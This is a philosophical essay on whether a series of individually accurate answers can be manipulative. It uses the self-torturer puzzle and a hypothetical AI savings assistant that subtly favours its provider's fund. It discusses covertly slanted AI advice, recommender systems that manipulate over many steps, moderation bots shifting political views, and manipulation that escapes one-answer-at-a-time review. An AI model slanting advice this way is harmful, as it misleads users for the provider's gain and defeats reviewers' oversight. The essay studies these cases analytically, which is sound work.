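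Tenenbaum and Raffman (2012), in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, object that someone might plan to stop at 25, change her mind, and stop at 26. She has more money and feels no worse, so it is hard to see what she did wrong. White objects that the solution does not cover a man who makes no plan, trusts himself to stop in time, and ends up at 1,000. He has not broken any plan, but he has obviously gone wrong. White would judge him by the plans he could reasonably have adopted at the start, whether or not he adopted one.

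Budolfson (2024) adds a practical problem in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*. The man has never lived with constant pain or with millions of dollars, so at setting 0 he can hardly know where the good settings are. Budolfson advises him to keep raising the setting until he can tell that he has passed the best one, and then stop.

### Vague projects

Tenenbaum and Raffman deny that the self-torturer must stop at any particular setting. They compare his situation to that of an author writing a book. She has to spend many afternoons writing, but she could skip any one of them to read the newspaper and still finish. If she reads the newspaper whenever she would rather, she never finishes, even though there was no particular moment at which she had to write. They call this "top-down irrationality", meaning that a pattern of choices can be irrational even if none of the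 choices in it is.

On their account, a vague project like this one requires the author to do enough work over the whole period. It also permits him to work on the book even when something else looks more attractive at that moment. The self-torturer has two such projects, making money and living a life fairly free of pain. He must stop at a setting that is acceptable for both, but he may choose any such setting.

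On this account, the same step can be right on its own and optional within a series. In one example, Barry has chronic back pain, and researchers offer him $100,000 for a single injection that will make the pain imperceptibly worse. He can reasonably accept, however bad his back already is. The self-torturer has a reason to refuse the same trade because he knows more offers will follow.

Elson's 2016 reply, *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, argues that this fails for most vague projects and for the self-torturer. If the puzzle is just a version of the paradox of the heap, it gives no reason to revise the theory of rational choice. White regards the account as incomplete.

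### Cyclical preferences and the best setting

Andreou, whose book *Choosing Well* Budolfson discusses, accepts that the self-torturer's cyclical preferences can be rational. She adds that he can sort the settings into categories, such as "terrible" and "fantastic", and that his ranking of the categories is not cyclical. It is irrational for him to end up in a lower category when a higher one was available. He may stop at any fantastic setting, even though he would prefer the one after it.

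Defenders of standard choice theory reply that there must be a best setting, perhaps with vague boundaries. At first each payment is worth more than the extra pain, and later it is worth less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the money from *n* steps is worth 200√*n* to him, since each payment matters less as he gets richer, and the pain is equivalent to a loss of 10*n*. He is best off at setting 100, with a net gain of 1,000. At 400 he is no better off than when he started, and at 1,000 he is 3,675 worse off. Moving from 100 to 101 leaves him only 0.025 worse off, but it is still a mistake. Budolfson notes that economists use the same reasoning to find the best level of pollution.

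The reply works only if pain can get worse without the sufferer noticing. Parfit accepts that it can, but others dispute this. Budolfson also describes a case that counts against the reply. Someone starts at the best setting and has one chance to move up by one in return for $10,000. She knows that this would make her slightly worse off overall, but it still seems reasonable to take the money.

Tenenbaum and Raffman raise another objection, using the example of smoking. Suppose each cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer and gives the same pleasure. The trade-off is then the same for the tenth cigarette as for the ten-thousandth. They argue that, under standard theory, a person with stable preferences must either always smoke or never smoke, though it seems perfectly rational to smoke a few and then quit. A company whose assistant gives one slanted answer to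 each new customer faces a similar series of choices. If the risk to each customer is the same, the company cannot tell from the next answer that it has gone too far.

### The reviewer and the amnesiac

A reviewer who approves outputs one at a time is in much the same position as the self-torturer. Each of the savings assistant's answers is accurate and relevant, which is a good reason to approve it, whether it is the first favourable answer or the sixtieth. If she acts on that reason every time, she will approve a year's advice that she might have rejected as a whole.

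Tenenbaum and Raffman describe a version of Quinn's self-torturer who forgets each step, thinks an accident caused his pain, and has no reason to expect another offer. He seems rational every time he turns the dial, even if he ends up in agony. A reviewer who sees one answer and its prompt, and knows nothing else about the assistant, is in the same position. A reviewer who knows that customers ask a hundred such questions a year is closer to Quinn's original character and has less excuse.

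Even the amnesiac feels the accumulated pain, though he misunderstands its cause. The reviewer doesn't feel the harm, because the customer bears the loss and the company collects the fees. So unless someone shows her the series, she cannot follow Budolfson's advice to continue until she can tell that she has gone too far.

With a running count, she could try the other solutions. She could fix a stopping point in advance, such as a quota of fifty favourable points per customer per year. She would then have to reject the fifty-first answer even though it is as good as the fiftieth, and she would find it hard to justify a limit of fifty over fifty-one. The University of Reading's *Why long term climate choices are hard to make* (2026) argues similarly that the reasons for choosing roughly a certain number are often too vague to rule out a slightly higher or lower one.

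Tenenbaum and Raffman's approach would require the year's advice to be balanced enough without specifying which answers to reject. Andreou's would have the reviewer sort whole years of advice into categories such as "balanced" and "badly slanted". Neither approach requires the reviewer to condemn any particular answer, but both require judging the whole year's advice, which a reviewer of single answers never sees.

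### One model or many

The company may run thousands of copies of the assistant at once. They share the same trained parameters, but each copy usually has no access to the others' conversations, so they are a bit like identical advisers who never meet. An assistant that remembers a customer's whole year is more like a single adviser.

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan, Clifton and colleagues (2025) adopt Daniel Dennett's view that we should attribute goals to a system when doing so helps predict what it does. Their example is a termite colony. It makes little sense to say that one termite aims to build a mound, but attributing that aim to the colony predicts its behaviour well. If we assume that the savings assistant aims to promote the fund, we can guess a single answer correctly only 60% of the time. Over a million answers, we could predict the number of favourable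 ones to within about a thousand, but we could do that just as well from the 60% rate alone. This test therefore gives little reason to credit the assistant with a goal.

Whether an AI system can intend anything is a further dispute. The company's responsibility for the total does not depend on it:

1. All of the assistant's answers come from one policy.
2. One company chose that policy and could have chosen an even-handed one.
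3. The policy largely determines how many answers favour the fund.
4. If those answers together do serious harm that an even-handed policy would have avoided, the choice of policy makes the whole difference.
5. So the company cannot excuse itself by pointing out that no single answer made a difference.

By Kagan's reckoning, the ten extra answers cost each customer an expected $60. If a million customers each ask a hundred questions, the company's single decision to slant the answers costs them $60 million. This makes the company responsible for a large harm, but it does not show that the company manipulated anyone, because it could have taken the same amount by openly raising its fees.

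The argument works best for the designed variant. In the trained variant, the company chose to release the assistant but did not choose the slant, so the second premise is true only in a weaker sense. The company could have chosen differently if it had measured the slant first, and how much blame it deserves depends on whether it should have measured it. The developer that trained the model and the investment company that wrote its instructions may also share the choice. In the chance variant, the policy was already even-handed, so there was no better choice to make.

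A company might also reach 60% gradually, through ten updates that each add one percentage point, and perhaps nobody would notice any single update's effect. The company would resemble a self-torturer, except that its customers would be the ones harmed. But because the company made all ten updates itself, we could still treat them as one act.

### Copies and competitors

The argument holds even if each customer receives only one answer. If a million customers ask one question each, about 100,000 who would otherwise have heard a point for an alternative hear one for the fund. The effect on each may be tiny, but the company still chose the total effect. A million independent human advisers would probably have different biases, some of which would cancel out, but copies of one model all have the same bias. Hammond and colleagues warn more generally that similarly trained AI agents might not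 fail independently.

The case changes if the answers come from several companies. Suppose the customer puts twenty questions to each of five companies' assistants, and each makes twelve points for the same expensive fund where an even-handed assistant would make ten. Fifty-five points are enough to make her move her savings, and she hears sixty. She would still hear fifty-eight if one company corrected its assistant, and fifty-six if two did. Only a third correction would bring the number below fifty-five. Each company can truthfully say that she would have lost the $600 even if it had corrected its own assistant, so the problem of many hands returns. Kahn's duties to refrain and to set up a common regulator apply here.

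But the companies' models may not be fully independent. Hammond and colleagues point out that AI developers often rely on shared tools and processes, which makes their systems more likely to fail in the same way. If all five assistants got their slant from one underlying model, its developer could have prevented the whole loss. Hammond and colleagues recommend keeping records, called ecosystem graphs, of which AI products depend on which models and datasets. These could help an investigator find out whether five similar slants have a common source.

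### Moderation bots that shift political views

Hammond and colleagues give the example of a group of moderation bots on a large social network that could "subtly but systematically manipulate" users' political views. Each bot has a narrow job, such as increasing engagement or filtering out unwanted content, and none has a political aim. Hammond and colleagues do not explain how the manipulation would happen, but one bot might hide posts that many users report, while another promotes posts that get many replies. If one party's supporters report more posts and also argue more under the posts they like, both bots will favour that party.

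This effect would depend more on how the bots' different jobs combine than on the sum of their contributions. Hammond and colleagues likewise distinguish emergent behaviour, which none of the parts shows by itself, from accumulation. They call the discussion of such effects in advanced AI "quite speculative" and knew of no case in which advanced AI agents had shown this sort of collective agency. The example therefore shows only how such a shift could happen.

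The argument's first premise fails here because the bots follow different policies. But if one platform runs them all, it still chose the combination and can change it. *Lecture II* (2024), on communicative justice, takes a similar view of harms that users jointly cause online, such as when many innocuous "likes" add up to widespread disrespect for someone. It holds the platform responsible for "knitting together" these acts into a harm, and argues that the platform should filter posts to reduce the effect, even if the users are not liable.

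The platform is responsible for the political shift, but people could still disagree about whether the shift was manipulation. On the Dennettian view, we could say the group of bots has a political goal if that helps predict what it does, even if nobody at the platform wanted the result. Someone who thinks manipulation requires a person's intention would call the shift an unintended side effect, at least until the platform noticed it and chose not to change the bots.

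## What accounts of manipulation say about a series of acts

Whether the moderation bots manipulated anyone depends partly on which account of manipulation is right. Most accounts describe a kind of influence, while others describe the influencer. The standard examples usually involve one person using a recognizable ploy on another, so it isn't obvious what each account implies about a hundred accurate answers, sixty of which mention a point in favor of the provider's own fund.

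### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they mean influence that people do not notice and "couldn't easily become aware of". This separates manipulation from rational persuasion and coercion, which are both done openly, since a persuader has to show people reasons and a robber has to make the threat clear.

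The savings customer can read every answer, but she can't see how the assistant chose between the two points. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) notes that the definition leaves open what has to be hidden, which could be the intended result, the psychological mechanism, or how the message was produced. If it is enough to hide how the message was produced, all hundred answers in the designed variant are manipulative, including the forty that favour an alternative, because the same secret rule produced them. But then nearly everything a chatbot writes would qualify, since few users know how it picks its words. If the lean itself has to be hidden, only the series qualifies, because one answer has no lean. The customer could hardly discover the lean, since she would have to count a year of answers and know what an even-handed count looks like.

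The definition may also be narrower than it sounds. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) quotes a fuller version by the same three writers, which requires the manipulator to act intentionally and exploit a weakness in how the target makes decisions. That rules out the trained and chance variants, where nobody intended the slant. It is unclear whether even the designed variant qualifies, because the weakness the assistant exploits is not obvious. It may be the customer's habit of judging a fund by how often she hears something good about it.

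Some philosophers think manipulation requires hidden intentions, but not necessarily hidden influence. In Gregory Whitfield's version, manipulators use methods that make their intentions deniable. This fits the designed variant well, because the company could defend any of the sixty answers by pointing out that an even-handed assistant might have given it. On this version, each answer can be manipulative by itself, since each conceals the same intention.

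The usual counterexamples are manipulative tactics that everyone can see. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides neither the nagging nor its purpose. Klenk adds the estate agent who bakes cookies before a viewing so that the house smells like a home, and the online subscription that is deliberately tiresome to cancel. The people targeted often know what is happening to them. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, mention two replies. Such tactics may really be coercion, or it may be enough that the manipulator means the influence to stay hidden.

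Klenk also objects on moral grounds that if manipulation is hidden by definition, exposing it ends it, so it becomes the victims' job to be alert. If the company printed "This assistant favours our own fund" under every answer, the influence would no longer be hidden and so would no longer count as manipulation, even if customers ignored the notice and bought as before. To apply this definition, a reviewer would need to know what the company had told its customers as well as how the assistant chose its points.

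### Trickery and mistakes

Robert Noggle (1996) defines manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it does not suit the situation, and attention if it is focused on something less relevant to the choice at hand.

One favourable answer does none of this. It gives the customer a true belief and draws her attention to something relevant. After a year, though, she may believe that the case for the provider's fund is stronger than the case for the alternatives, when the reasons are equally good. Sixty answers encouraged this false belief without any of them stating it. The series can therefore be trickery even though no single answer leaves her with anything faulty. Since Noggle's definition concerns attempts, we could also call each answer part of an attempt to mislead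 her, even if it has no effect by itself.

Philosophers disagree about whose ideals count. Noggle uses the influencer's own, so if the company's directors sincerely believe that their fund deserves 60% of the mentions, they are not trying to give anyone a faulty belief, even if they are wrong. Other philosophers, including Jason Hanna, use an objective standard, under which the directors' sincerity would not settle the matter. To apply Noggle's account, a reviewer needs to know what the directors thought of their fund. Applying Hanna's requires an independent comparison of the funds.

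Anne Barnhill (2014) similarly defines manipulation as directly influencing someone so that they fall short of such ideals, typically in a way that is not in their interest. Her definition does not mention an attempt, and she leaves open whether the influence has to be intentional. If it does not, even the chance variant could be manipulation, because an unlucky run of sixty favourable answers could leave the customer with the same mistaken belief.

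In a chapter of *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, edited by Jongepier and Klenk (2022), Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson argue that a definition like this is too broad. They imagine Jane, who is superstitious about stepping on cracks in the pavement and mistakes a thin streak of mud for one. The mud gives her a false belief, an unwarranted fear and a pointless desire to avoid it, but it does not manipulate her. A person can also have such an effect without manipulating anyone. Daniel, who has left a relationship built on heavy drinking, wants to buy alcohol when he sees a stranger who looks like his former partner.

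Pepp and her co-authors therefore add a condition. Something that influences people is manipulative only if its tendency to influence them that way helps explain why it occurs. The mud frightens people, but that does not explain why it looks like a crack. In the chance variant, the sixty favourable answers win customers over, but that does not explain why they occurred, so the condition excludes them. In the designed variant, the company set up the lean to win customers over, so the answers meet the condition.

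Trickery accounts have trouble explaining manipulation by pressure. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes Mark, a terrible cook who tells his wife that he will hurt himself unless she eats what he has made. He is manipulating her, but he need not be trying to give her any faulty belief or emotion. Klenk also describes a school cafeteria manager who places healthy food where pupils are most likely to take it. The manager wants them to eat better and does not care whether they reason badly when they choose it.

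Noggle's Mistake Account (2025) treats manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. It is meant to cover pressure as well, since a target who gives in to pressure makes the mistake of acting against her own better judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether this explanation of pressure will prove convincing. Extending the account to pressure changes little for the savings assistant, because the customer's mistake would still be to misjudge the balance of reasons after many answers. A reviewer would need evidence of what the customer came to believe, which the answers alone do not provide.

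### Pressure

Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King (1986) place manipulation between persuasion and coercion. In one of their examples, a doctor makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced he needs it, but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. The patient could have refused, so this is not coercion, but refusing would have been awkward.

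The savings assistant applies no pressure of this kind. The customer asks a question, gets an accurate answer and loses nothing by ignoring it. This is true of one answer and of all hundred together, in all three variants. If she had said she was not interested and the assistant had kept bringing up the fund, it would have been pressuring her by nagging. A reviewer could recognize the nagging only by reading the earlier exchanges.

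The savings assistant may still be manipulative even though it applies no pressure. Most philosophers who describe manipulation as pressure think only that some manipulation takes this form. A con artist, for example, can misdirect someone without pressuring her. Several philosophers therefore define manipulation as either trickery or pressure. Under that definition, the verdict on the savings assistant still depends on the trickery accounts. Klenk objects that the definition doesn't explain what trickery and pressure have in common. It also makes the word "manipulation" less useful to designers, because a remedy for trickery, such as a disclaimer, may do nothing about pressure.

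### Failure to track reasons

Many philosophers say that manipulation bypasses or subverts people's reason. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, agrees that it often does. He imagines a doctor who thinks an expensive treatment would be wasted on his ninety-year-old patient. The doctor uses one accurate sentence to exploit a bias in how people respond to risk. He tells her that 10% of patients do not survive the treatment, rather than that 90% do, and she turns it down.

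Gorin argues, however, that someone can manipulate people using nothing but good reasons. In his example "Trust Me", a man plans to tell a friend an outrageous lie in two months. To win her trust, he spends those months giving her sensible advice, sound arguments and true information that she can easily check. He then has to leave the country and never tells the lie. A year later she reads about the plan in his journal. Gorin thinks she could reasonably conclude that he had been manipulating her all along, and that even a sound argument he gave her in the first week was manipulative.

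This case closely resembles a series of benign outputs. A reviewer who checked each conversation would find only good advice, and the one objectionable act never happens. Yet Gorin finds the manipulation in each piece of advice, rather than in the series, because of the plan behind it. If he is right, each favourable answer in the designed variant is also manipulative, and so are the forty answers that favour alternatives if the company kept them in to make the assistant look balanced. To recognize the manipulation, the reviewer would have to find a record of the company's plan, equivalent to the journal.

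Some people will not share Gorin's intuition, and could say that the man was preparing to manipulate his friend but never got the chance. The charge against the savings company is stronger because its plan does not depend on a later lie, since the favourable answers are themselves supposed to sell the fund.

Gorin uses examples like this against both Noggle and Claudia Mills. Mills holds that manipulators pass off bad reasons as good ones and judge reasons only by how well they persuade. Gorin replies that a good reason sometimes persuades best. He describes a presidential candidate who cares only about global warming but knows she cannot win by campaigning on it. She adopts whatever other policies are popular, argues for them well and wins. Gorin thinks she acted manipulatively, even if those policies are right and people voted for her because of them.

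In later work, Gorin defines manipulation as "a process of influence that deliberately fails to track reasons". One way to understand tracking is to ask what would happen if the reasons changed. Suppose a rival fund halves its fees. An adviser who tracks reasons will start to mention the rival more often. If the savings assistant still favours its provider's fund just as strongly, something other than the funds' merits explains why. A reviewer could test this by changing the facts and collecting many answers under each set of facts. She could learn almost nothing from one answer, so it is natural to judge the process.

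In a related account, Massimo Renzo (2025) argues that manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that those people either do the wrong thing or do the right thing for the wrong reason. The company could therefore be manipulating the customer even if its fund suits her best. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that accounts of this kind need to specify which reasons they mean. A customer who trusts the assistant and carefully weighs everything it tells her is responding well to the reasons she knows about, but she may be responding badly to the full set of reasons, which includes those she hasn't been told.

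The company might say that the assistant has to mention something, and that whatever it mentions will influence her. Some defenders of nudges, which are subtle attempts to steer people towards better choices, argue similarly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of a man on a subway train so crowded that passengers cannot help bumping into each other. The crowding does not entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. Likewise, even if some unplanned influence is unavoidable, it does not follow that the company may deliberately steer her in one direction.

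### Carelessness about reasons

On Michael Klenk's account, manipulators choose a method of influence because it works, without caring whether it reveals reasons to the other person. Mark wants his wife to eat and the cafeteria manager wants the pupils to choose salad, but neither picks a method because it helps people see why they should. Klenk compares manipulation to bullshit in Harry Frankfurt's sense, which is speech by someone who does not care whether it is true.

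In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk states the account as two conditions. Someone who intends to influence another person manipulates her if either condition is false:

1. If the method had not revealed reasons to her, the influencer would have chosen a different one.
2. Any method that the influencer chose would have revealed reasons to her.

The result for the savings assistant depends on what counts as the method. If the method is mentioning one true and relevant point, a company that would never allow a false or irrelevant point meets both conditions, and the answer is not manipulative. If the method is the rule of favouring the fund 60% of the time, the first condition is not met, because the company chose that rule because it sells the fund and would have chosen it whether or not it helped customers see their reasons. The second description seems more accurate in the designed variant,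 because the company never decided on any particular answer.

Klenk doubts that anyone can recognize manipulation from the text alone, since the sentence "you promised to give it to me!" might belong to a guilt trip or to an innocent conversation. For AI systems, Klenk suggests comparing what a system wrote with what it would have written if it had aimed to reveal reasons, and treating a difference as a sign of indifference. This comparison fails for a single savings answer, because an assistant that aimed to inform the customer could easily have written the same thing. The difference between 60% and 50% would show over many answers if the reviewer knew what an informative assistant would do.

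Making everything depend on why the influencer chose a method creates a problem. Suppose the company builds a perfectly even-handed assistant purely because it discovers that customers buy more from one, and would have built a slanted one if that had sold better. By Klenk's first condition, the even-handed assistant is manipulative. Gorin might accept this, since the case resembles that of his presidential candidate, but many people would find it hard to believe that customers who received balanced advice were manipulated. Klenk acknowledges a related risk, that all generative AI might turn out to be manipulative because none of it is really concerned with revealing reasons.

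### Manipulativeness as a vice

Marcia Baron (2003) treats manipulativeness as a character trait, a vice of excess in how far someone tries to influence others and in the methods, occasions, people and purposes involved. The opposite vice is failing to speak up when one should, for instance by letting a drunk guest drive home.

A vice becomes apparent over time. One pushy remark does not make someone manipulative, and a manipulative person also says plenty of harmless things. Baron's account therefore lets us call the savings assistant manipulative without calling any single answer manipulative. People often talk about each other this way, and might call a colleague manipulative without being able to name one decisive example.

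The designed variant less clearly shows an excess, because the assistant speaks only when the customer asks and gives her the other side forty times. The excess would have to lie in the purpose, since the company is using a service that looks like advice to make sales. A reviewer would want to see how the assistant treats many customers and whom the pattern benefits. It is also debatable whether a chatbot has a character at all, although its policy is a lasting disposition and so plays a similar role. In the chance variant the assistant has no such disposition, so the customer's lopsided year is misleading evidence about it.

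The main difficulty is that someone can go too far in influencing others without manipulating them. Coercion is one example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also mentions a person who keeps offering rational arguments to someone who has the right to decide for herself and has made clear that she does not want to hear them. This is overbearing but does not seem manipulative.

### Accounts without a definition

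Felicia Ackerman (1995) thinks no single feature is present in all manipulation. She lists several that tend to go with it, such as deception, pressure, shrewdness, an appeal to non-rational impulses and interference with deliberation. In her view, none of these is sufficient by itself, and there is no precise rule about which combinations are.

Shlomo Cohen (2025) develops this idea. He argues that cases of manipulation resemble clear examples to varying degrees and share a metaphor, in which the manipulator operates someone as if she were a machine. The metaphor fits a case better when more of the following features are present. The influencer may intend to operate her in this way, get inside her head or exploit her psychological weaknesses. The influence may lack transparency, have effects that she doesn't want, or differ from what one would expect in the situation.

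One favourable answer has at most a trace of these features, but the whole year in the designed variant has more. The company wants to steer the customer and does not tell her, she may pay fees she would rather avoid, and people expect an adviser to be even-handed. But the assistant does not study her fears or adapt to her moods, so the year falls between clear manipulation and clear innocence. The trained variant is further from clear manipulation because it lacks the company's intention, and the chance variant is further still. A similar assistant that remembered what had swayed her before, and used it, would be closer to clear manipulation.

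These accounts easily explain how benign answers could add up to something manipulative, since a series can have features that its members lack. But they don't specify where a reviewer should draw the line. Jongepier and Klenk think people can still study manipulation, just as geologists can study mountains without a precise definition of a mountain. They add that if cases of manipulation have nothing in common, there may be no single moral reason against all of them. Cohen denies that manipulation is even typically bad. He counts small kindnesses as manipulation, such as calming someone's insecurities to make a conversation go smoothly. If he is right, a reviewer who established that the savings assistant was manipulative would still have to explain what was wrong with its behavior.

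Barnhill suggests that when people call something manipulative, it is often more useful to identify the feature that bothers them and ask whether that feature is objectionable. In the designed variant, the feature is probably that customers expect even-handed advice and the company secretly gives them something else.

### Intention and AI systems

On the common view, only a being capable of intentions can manipulate. Jongepier and Klenk introduce this view with Baron's example of an odd apology, in which someone says sorry for having manipulated a friend but adds that she did not mean to and did not know she was doing it. Some accounts, such as Noggle's of 1996, also require an intention with a particular content. But Baron herself thinks it is enough to want to get someone to do something and to be reckless about how. Kate Manne describes a woman called Joan, who makes relatives who neglect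 her feel guilty by giving them lavish presents. Manne considers this manipulative even though Joan does not consciously want them to feel guilty.

In the designed variant, it doesn't matter much whether a chatbot can have intentions, because the company has them and the chatbot is its tool. The trained variant is harder, since nobody wanted the lean. Carroll and colleagues wrote about cases where a system influences people in ways its designers did not intend. They describe possible notions of manipulation along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

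A system has an incentive to do something if doing it increases its reward, or reduces its loss, in training. Researchers can find incentives by drawing a diagram of what affects what. The system has an incentive to change a customer's opinion if a path in the diagram runs from its answers, through her opinion, to its reward. Such a path exists if training rewards the savings assistant whenever customers put money into the fund, but not if training rewards only the accuracy of each answer. Even without that incentive, the assistant might slant its answers toward the fund, because it could have learned to do so from slanted text in its training data. An incentive also doesn't guarantee the behaviour, because the system may never learn that the behaviour increases its reward.

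The length of time over which a system optimizes also matters. Carroll and colleagues note that a recommender system cannot get a user addicted in a single step, but a capable one that optimizes over many steps might. If the savings assistant's reward depended on how much money was in the fund at the end of the year, it would have an incentive to use many small influences. Carroll and colleagues expect such strategies to be harder to detect. They add that training for short-term results may not prevent them, because repeatedly retraining and adjusting a system and keeping whichever version makes the most money can itself favour long-term manipulation.

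They say a system has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour will affect some objective. They make no claim about whether it has a mind. They discuss a definition by Henry Ashton that has four conditions: the system could have acted differently, it can observe whether the result occurs, it foresees that its action will cause the result, and the result benefits it. The savings assistant meets the first condition, because it could have mentioned the other point. But if it has no access to the customer's account, it cannot observe whether she moves her money, so it does not intend that result in Ashton's sense. An assistant connected to her account could observe this, so it might intend the result.

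Carroll and colleagues want intent to distinguish a deliberate, systematic pattern from a chance occurrence. If a system trying out actions at random does something covert and harmful that its training would reward, they think it would be too strict to call this manipulation, because the system does not do it consistently. Only a series of acts can show consistency, but consistency does not prove intent, since a bias copied from training data can be perfectly consistent without any planning.

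Carroll and colleagues treat covertness as a matter of degree and consider it a likely requirement for manipulation. They have trouble saying exactly what people must be unaware of and how to measure it. Asking users whether they noticed a system trying to change their behaviour may itself encourage them to say yes.

Whether the assistant harmed the customer depends on what it is compared with. Suppose she ends the year $600 worse off than she would have been with an even-handed assistant. With no assistant, she would have left her savings uninvested and been $1,000 worse off than with the even-handed one. The slanted assistant has then cost her $600 compared with an even-handed one, but gained her $400 compared with none. Carroll and colleagues describe similar difficulties with recommender systems, where the comparison might be with random recommendations, a competitor's system or no platform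 at all. They consider the choice of comparison unavoidably a value judgment.

Klenk (2024) argues that a definition of manipulation for AI should not depend on intent. One of his examples is software that shows different versions of a web page to different visitors and automatically adopts the most successful. A shop owner who uses it only to increase sales may end up with a manipulative page that nobody designed to trick anyone. If the savings company tested ten versions of its assistant and kept the one that sold most, it could end up with a slanted assistant in the same way. This would be manipulation on Klenk's account, because the company took whatever worked, but not on Noggle's (1996). However, Klenk agrees with most of the literature that purely accidental influence is not manipulation, so the chance variant is still excluded.

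The condition that Pepp and her co-authors propose gives a similar result, but it depends on how the lean arose. The condition holds if training strengthened the lean because it sold the fund, and fails if the assistant leans only because the fund's name happened to appear often in its training data. An assistant that learned its lean from the company's brochures falls between these cases, because the brochures leaned toward the fund to win customers over and the assistant only copied them. A reviewer would need the training history to tell these cases apart.

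The 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article sets out several responses to such systems. We could drop the requirement of intention, keep it and deny that the systems manipulate, or say that they manipulate only in a looser sense. We could also call a system manipulative because its designers took too little care to prevent manipulative behaviour. Under the last response, whether the trained variant is manipulative would depend partly on whether the company checked for a slant before releasing the assistant.

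In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk (2022) distinguishes acting manipulatively from being manipulated and focuses on the victim. He proposes that someone's behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way. For example, Iago lies to Othello, who comes to believe that his wife is unfaithful and kills her. Othello would have been just as much a victim if Iago had been a robot. If Othello had got the same false belief from a bad dream, the result would still have been tragic, but nobody would say that he had been manipulated.

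On this view, we judge the customer's decision to move her savings. The chance variant resembles the bad dream. In the trained variant, she could have been manipulated even if nobody acted manipulatively, as long as the slant wronged her, which it might have if the company had promised her impartial advice. A reviewer would then need to know what the company owed her and whether the slant explains her decision, neither of which is written in the answers.

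### Verdicts on the savings assistant

A "yes" for one answer does not mean that someone who read it could tell.

| Account | One favourable answer, designed variant | The year's answers, designed variant | Trained variant | Chance variant | What a reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Only if a hidden selection rule is enough | Yes, if the lean exploits a weakness | No, because nobody intended it | No | What customers were told, and the selection rule |
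| Trickery, Noggle 1996 | At most part of an attempt | Yes, if the company knows that the lean misleads | No | No | What the company believed about the funds |
| Trickery, Barnhill | No | Yes, if the customer's view becomes faulty | Yes, if intention is unnecessary | Yes, if intention is unnecessary | The effect on her beliefs and interests |
| Mistake Account | No | Yes, if she misjudges the funds | Depends on whether intention is necessary | Depends on whether intention is necessary | Evidence of her mistake and its cause |
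| Pressure | No | No | No | No | What happens when she declines |
| Failure to track reasons | Yes for Gorin, because of the plan | Yes | No, because it is not deliberate | No | The plan, or how answers change with the facts |
| Carelessness | Depends on whether the method is the answer or the rule | Yes | Yes, if the company kept whatever sold | No | Why the company chose the rule, and what an informative assistant would say |
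| Vice | No | Perhaps, because of the purpose | Doubtful | No | Conduct towards many customers, and whom it benefits |
| Cluster views | Hardly | Borderline | Weaker case | Weakest case | As many of the features as possible |
| Manipulated behaviour | Only if it explains her decision | Yes, if the slant wronged her and explains her decision | Yes, on the same condition | No | What the company owed her, and why she decided |

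## Whether a series can be manipulative when none of its parts is

Several accounts of manipulation clear each of the savings assistant's answers but condemn the year's answers taken together, at least in the designed variant. This is a puzzling combination, because the year's advice consists of nothing but those answers. One argument for accepting it runs as follows:

1. The customer is a victim of manipulation.
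2. Nobody is a victim of manipulation unless something done to them is manipulative.
3. No single answer that the assistant gave her is manipulative.
4. So the series of answers is manipulative.

The argument assumes that the individual answers and the whole series are the only things anyone did to the customer. But the company also chose the lean before she asked her first question, and someone could accept all three premises and say that this choice was the manipulative act. However, the choice affects her only through the answers. If the company had chosen the lean but never launched the assistant, it would have manipulated nobody. So it still matters whether the manipulation is in the individual answers or only in the whole series.

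### Examining the premises

The evidence for the first premise is mostly how people would react to the facts. A customer who found the company's instruction to favour its own fund would probably say that the company had manipulated her. She would be very unlikely to say so if she learned that the assistant was even-handed and her lopsided year was a fluke. In the trained variant, people's reactions would probably differ. Even in the designed variant, she might instead say that the company had misled or cheated her, so someone who rejects the first premise can still agree that she has a complaint.

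The second premise leaves open how large the "something" has to be, so it could be the whole series. A concert, for example, can deafen someone even though no single note would. A more serious challenge is Klenk's idea that an injustice can make someone's behaviour manipulated even if nobody acted manipulatively. If Klenk is right, the customer in the trained variant could be a victim of manipulation although nothing done to her was manipulative, and the argument would fail for that variant. It would still hold for the designed variant, because on Klenk's account the company did act manipulatively there.

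The third premise is ambiguous. It may mean that nobody who saw only one answer and its prompt would call the answer manipulative. Or it may mean that the answer is not manipulative, whatever else we learn about it. The example stipulates only the first claim, but the argument needs the second, which is stronger. A birthday card from a swindler to the rich widow he is courting reads like any other, but few people would call it innocent once they knew who sent it and why.

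Whether a series can be manipulative when none of its parts is depends on what makes an influence manipulative. No general rule about parts and wholes settles the question, because properties differ in this respect. A wall of red bricks is red, but a crowd can be large without containing any large people. Manipulativeness could be more like redness or more like size.

### Why Parfit's principle is not enough

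Parfit held that an act that harms nobody by itself can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. By analogy, an answer might be manipulative because it belongs to a set of answers that together manipulate. But the principle only explains why a member is wrong once we know that the set is, so it can't be used to establish that the set is manipulative. It also depends on harm, and the customer may have been manipulated even if she ends the year richer.

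Being wrong also differs from being manipulative. An act can be wrong for many reasons, including what other people are doing at the time. Calling it manipulative describes how it influences someone, or what the influencer is trying to do. In Kutz's picnic example, the friend who fetched the drinks may owe the gardener something, but she did not trample any flowers. Similarly, the other fifty-nine answers could make it wrong to give one answer without making that answer manipulative.

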